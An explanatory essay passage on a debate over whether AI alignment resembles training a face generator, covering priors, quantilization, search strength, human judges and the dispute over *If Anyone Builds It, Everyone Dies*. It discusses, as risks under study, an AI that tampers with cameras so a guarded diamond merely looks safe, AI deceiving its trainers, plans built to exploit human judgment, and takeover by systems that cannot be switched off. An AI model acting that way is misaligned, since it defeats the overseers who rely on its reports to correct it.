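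One of Cannell's critics answered that using a prior means giving up quality for typicality. This does little harm with faces, because faces are common in the training photographs, but many good futures would look strange to us now. As a test, he proposed training a diffusion model on all kinds of images except faces, then using a classifier to steer it toward faces. He predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get. Jenner and Treutlein make the related point that a generator can learn to sample from existing examples, but there are no examples of performance beyond what people can do. The obvious way to get such performance is to optimize against a classifier, which brings back the original problem.

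Protein design gives Cannell's side some support. Many of the designed proteins folded even though their sequences were unrelated to natural ones, so a prior learned from known examples can help a search find valid examples that are very different from them. But the researchers could make each protein and discard the failures.

The source of the prior also matters. Erdil pointed out that a planner which learns only from what people do can't produce plans that no person would think of. Quantilization tries to improve on imitation safely by choosing at random from the best-scoring share of human-like actions. If it chooses from the top 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under imitation. But Erdil noted that a person might take the action "build an AI that maximizes something", and that this action could score well. Cannell would instead train the prior on events simulated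 by the AI's own model of the world, which would allow plans that no person has tried. However, such a prior favours realistic plans, and a disastrous plan may be realistic, so preventing disaster would be left mostly to the classifier.

The most direct evidence on this part of the dispute comes from experiments that keep the generator and classifier fixed and change only the search procedure. These experiments can show what a given procedure does, but not which one developers will choose if maximizing is more profitable.

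### How strong the search would be

Earlier in her essay, Grace points out that exact maximization would take too much computation for any real system, so every real AI, like every person, only approximates it to some degree. She thinks customers might prefer systems that stay well short of it. If maximizing tends to produce bad results whenever the goal is slightly wrong, it will also produce many small annoyances that make a product less useful.

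Jenner and Treutlein reply that the difficulty of the task matters more than the design of the AI. A system that reliably does something humanity has failed to do must find new and strange ways of doing it, whether or not it maximizes anything. Preventing all disease might require such methods, but driving a car between two places doesn't.

Erdil added that rare errors can matter even without a strong search. He guessed that among a million faces from the website, at least one or two would look very unrealistic. That hardly matters for faces, because a bad picture does no damage and the developers can correct the model afterwards. But if an AI makes ten million decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance that it never causes one is about 1 in 22,000. Fernandez said he would trust the face generator even if the whole world depended on it drawing one face. Erdil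 thought this missed the point, because the generator would still be doing the task it was trained on.

Best-of-n experiments show how true quality changes as the search gets stronger, but only up to the largest n tested.

### People as judges of outcomes

Fernandez thought Erdil had found an important difference between faces and values. People can almost always tell whether a picture looks like a face, but they are much worse at telling whether a plan will turn out well, or even whether it already has. They also agree far more about what a face is than about what a good world would be.

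One example in the conversation was an AI whose job is to keep a diamond safe in a room. People check on the diamond through cameras, so an AI that tampers with the cameras can look as successful as one that protects the diamond. Jenner and Treutlein consider this kind of failure more important than a shortage of data. If people approve of both situations, more of their labels will only teach the AI more precisely to value what looks good to them. In classifier terms, the network may have learned its category perfectly, and the fault is in the standard used for labeling. A critic of Cannell's concluded that fooling the judges has to be at least as hard as doing the task, a condition that is less likely to hold for harder tasks.

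Cannell was more hopeful. He observed that networks could recognize objects better than people years before they could generate realistic pictures. If the same holds for plans, recognizing a bad one may be much easier than inventing a good one. But networks learned to recognize objects from labels that people could supply reliably. People would mislabel the plans that worry his critics, so the comparison is weakest for those plans.

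Human judgment may not be a fully reliable standard for faces either. One commenter suspected that an image designed to excite a particular person's face-recognizing brain cells as strongly as possible would look horrifying. Another replied that cartoons, with their exaggerated features, may already be a step in that direction, yet they look fine. Experiments have shown that altering a photograph using a robust classifier's gradients can change which animal people report seeing in it. So a search can also target people's judgments, and an image or plan that exploits them would pass any test that relied on those judgments alone.

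To study this, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and the people judging do not. They can then optimize for the judges' approval and measure how often the judges approve a wrong answer. The right answers can come from mathematics problems or laboratory tests, but not from a second reward model that learned from the same mistaken people.

### The argument over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

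In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that training methods like today's give AI systems preferences that are practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children and gave them, among other things, a taste for ice cream.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they consider it more like human learning. In their example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too. Their position is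 close to Grace's view that we get roughly what we train for, but their example is a moral belief instead of a face.

The strength of the faces argument and the overall level of AI risk are separate questions, as Erdil's part in both debates shows. In the earlier conversation, he called the argument from faces one of the weakest parts of Grace's essay, but also said he was less worried about AI than she was.

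The book answers such optimism with an argument similar to Soares's tweet, that many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly in ordinary situations and most of them would have terrible results if the AI pursued them as hard as it could. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would make us suspect that a co-worker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. In November 2025 they wrote that millions of people used AI every day, in many situations that its training data had not covered, and rarely, if ever, caught it plotting to kill everyone. They call a theory unfalsifiable if it predicts failure only in systems that don't exist yet. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that some failures, such as deceiving one's trainers, require abilities that weaker models lack, so the absence of those failures in weaker models is poor evidence about stronger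 ones.

The two sides also interpret adversarial inputs differently. Yudkowsky and Soares take chatbots' strange behaviour under hostile prompts as a sign of how a smarter AI might act in new surroundings. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to think anyone will choose a superintelligent AI's inputs to make it fail. That is a fair reply about outside attackers, but an AI that searches for the plan its own value model scores highest would be choosing inputs much as an attacker does, even without hostile intent. The reply is much stronger if the AI samples sensible plans and searches only moderately.

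They also disagree about whether people could keep correcting the classifier. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to gain power gradually, which would let developers find and fix faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The book argues that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and that those methods must work the first time on a system that could. Researchers can test part of this by correcting a weaker model's faults and checking whether the same methods still work on a stronger one. But even if the methods kept working, the tests would cover only systems that people could still switch off.
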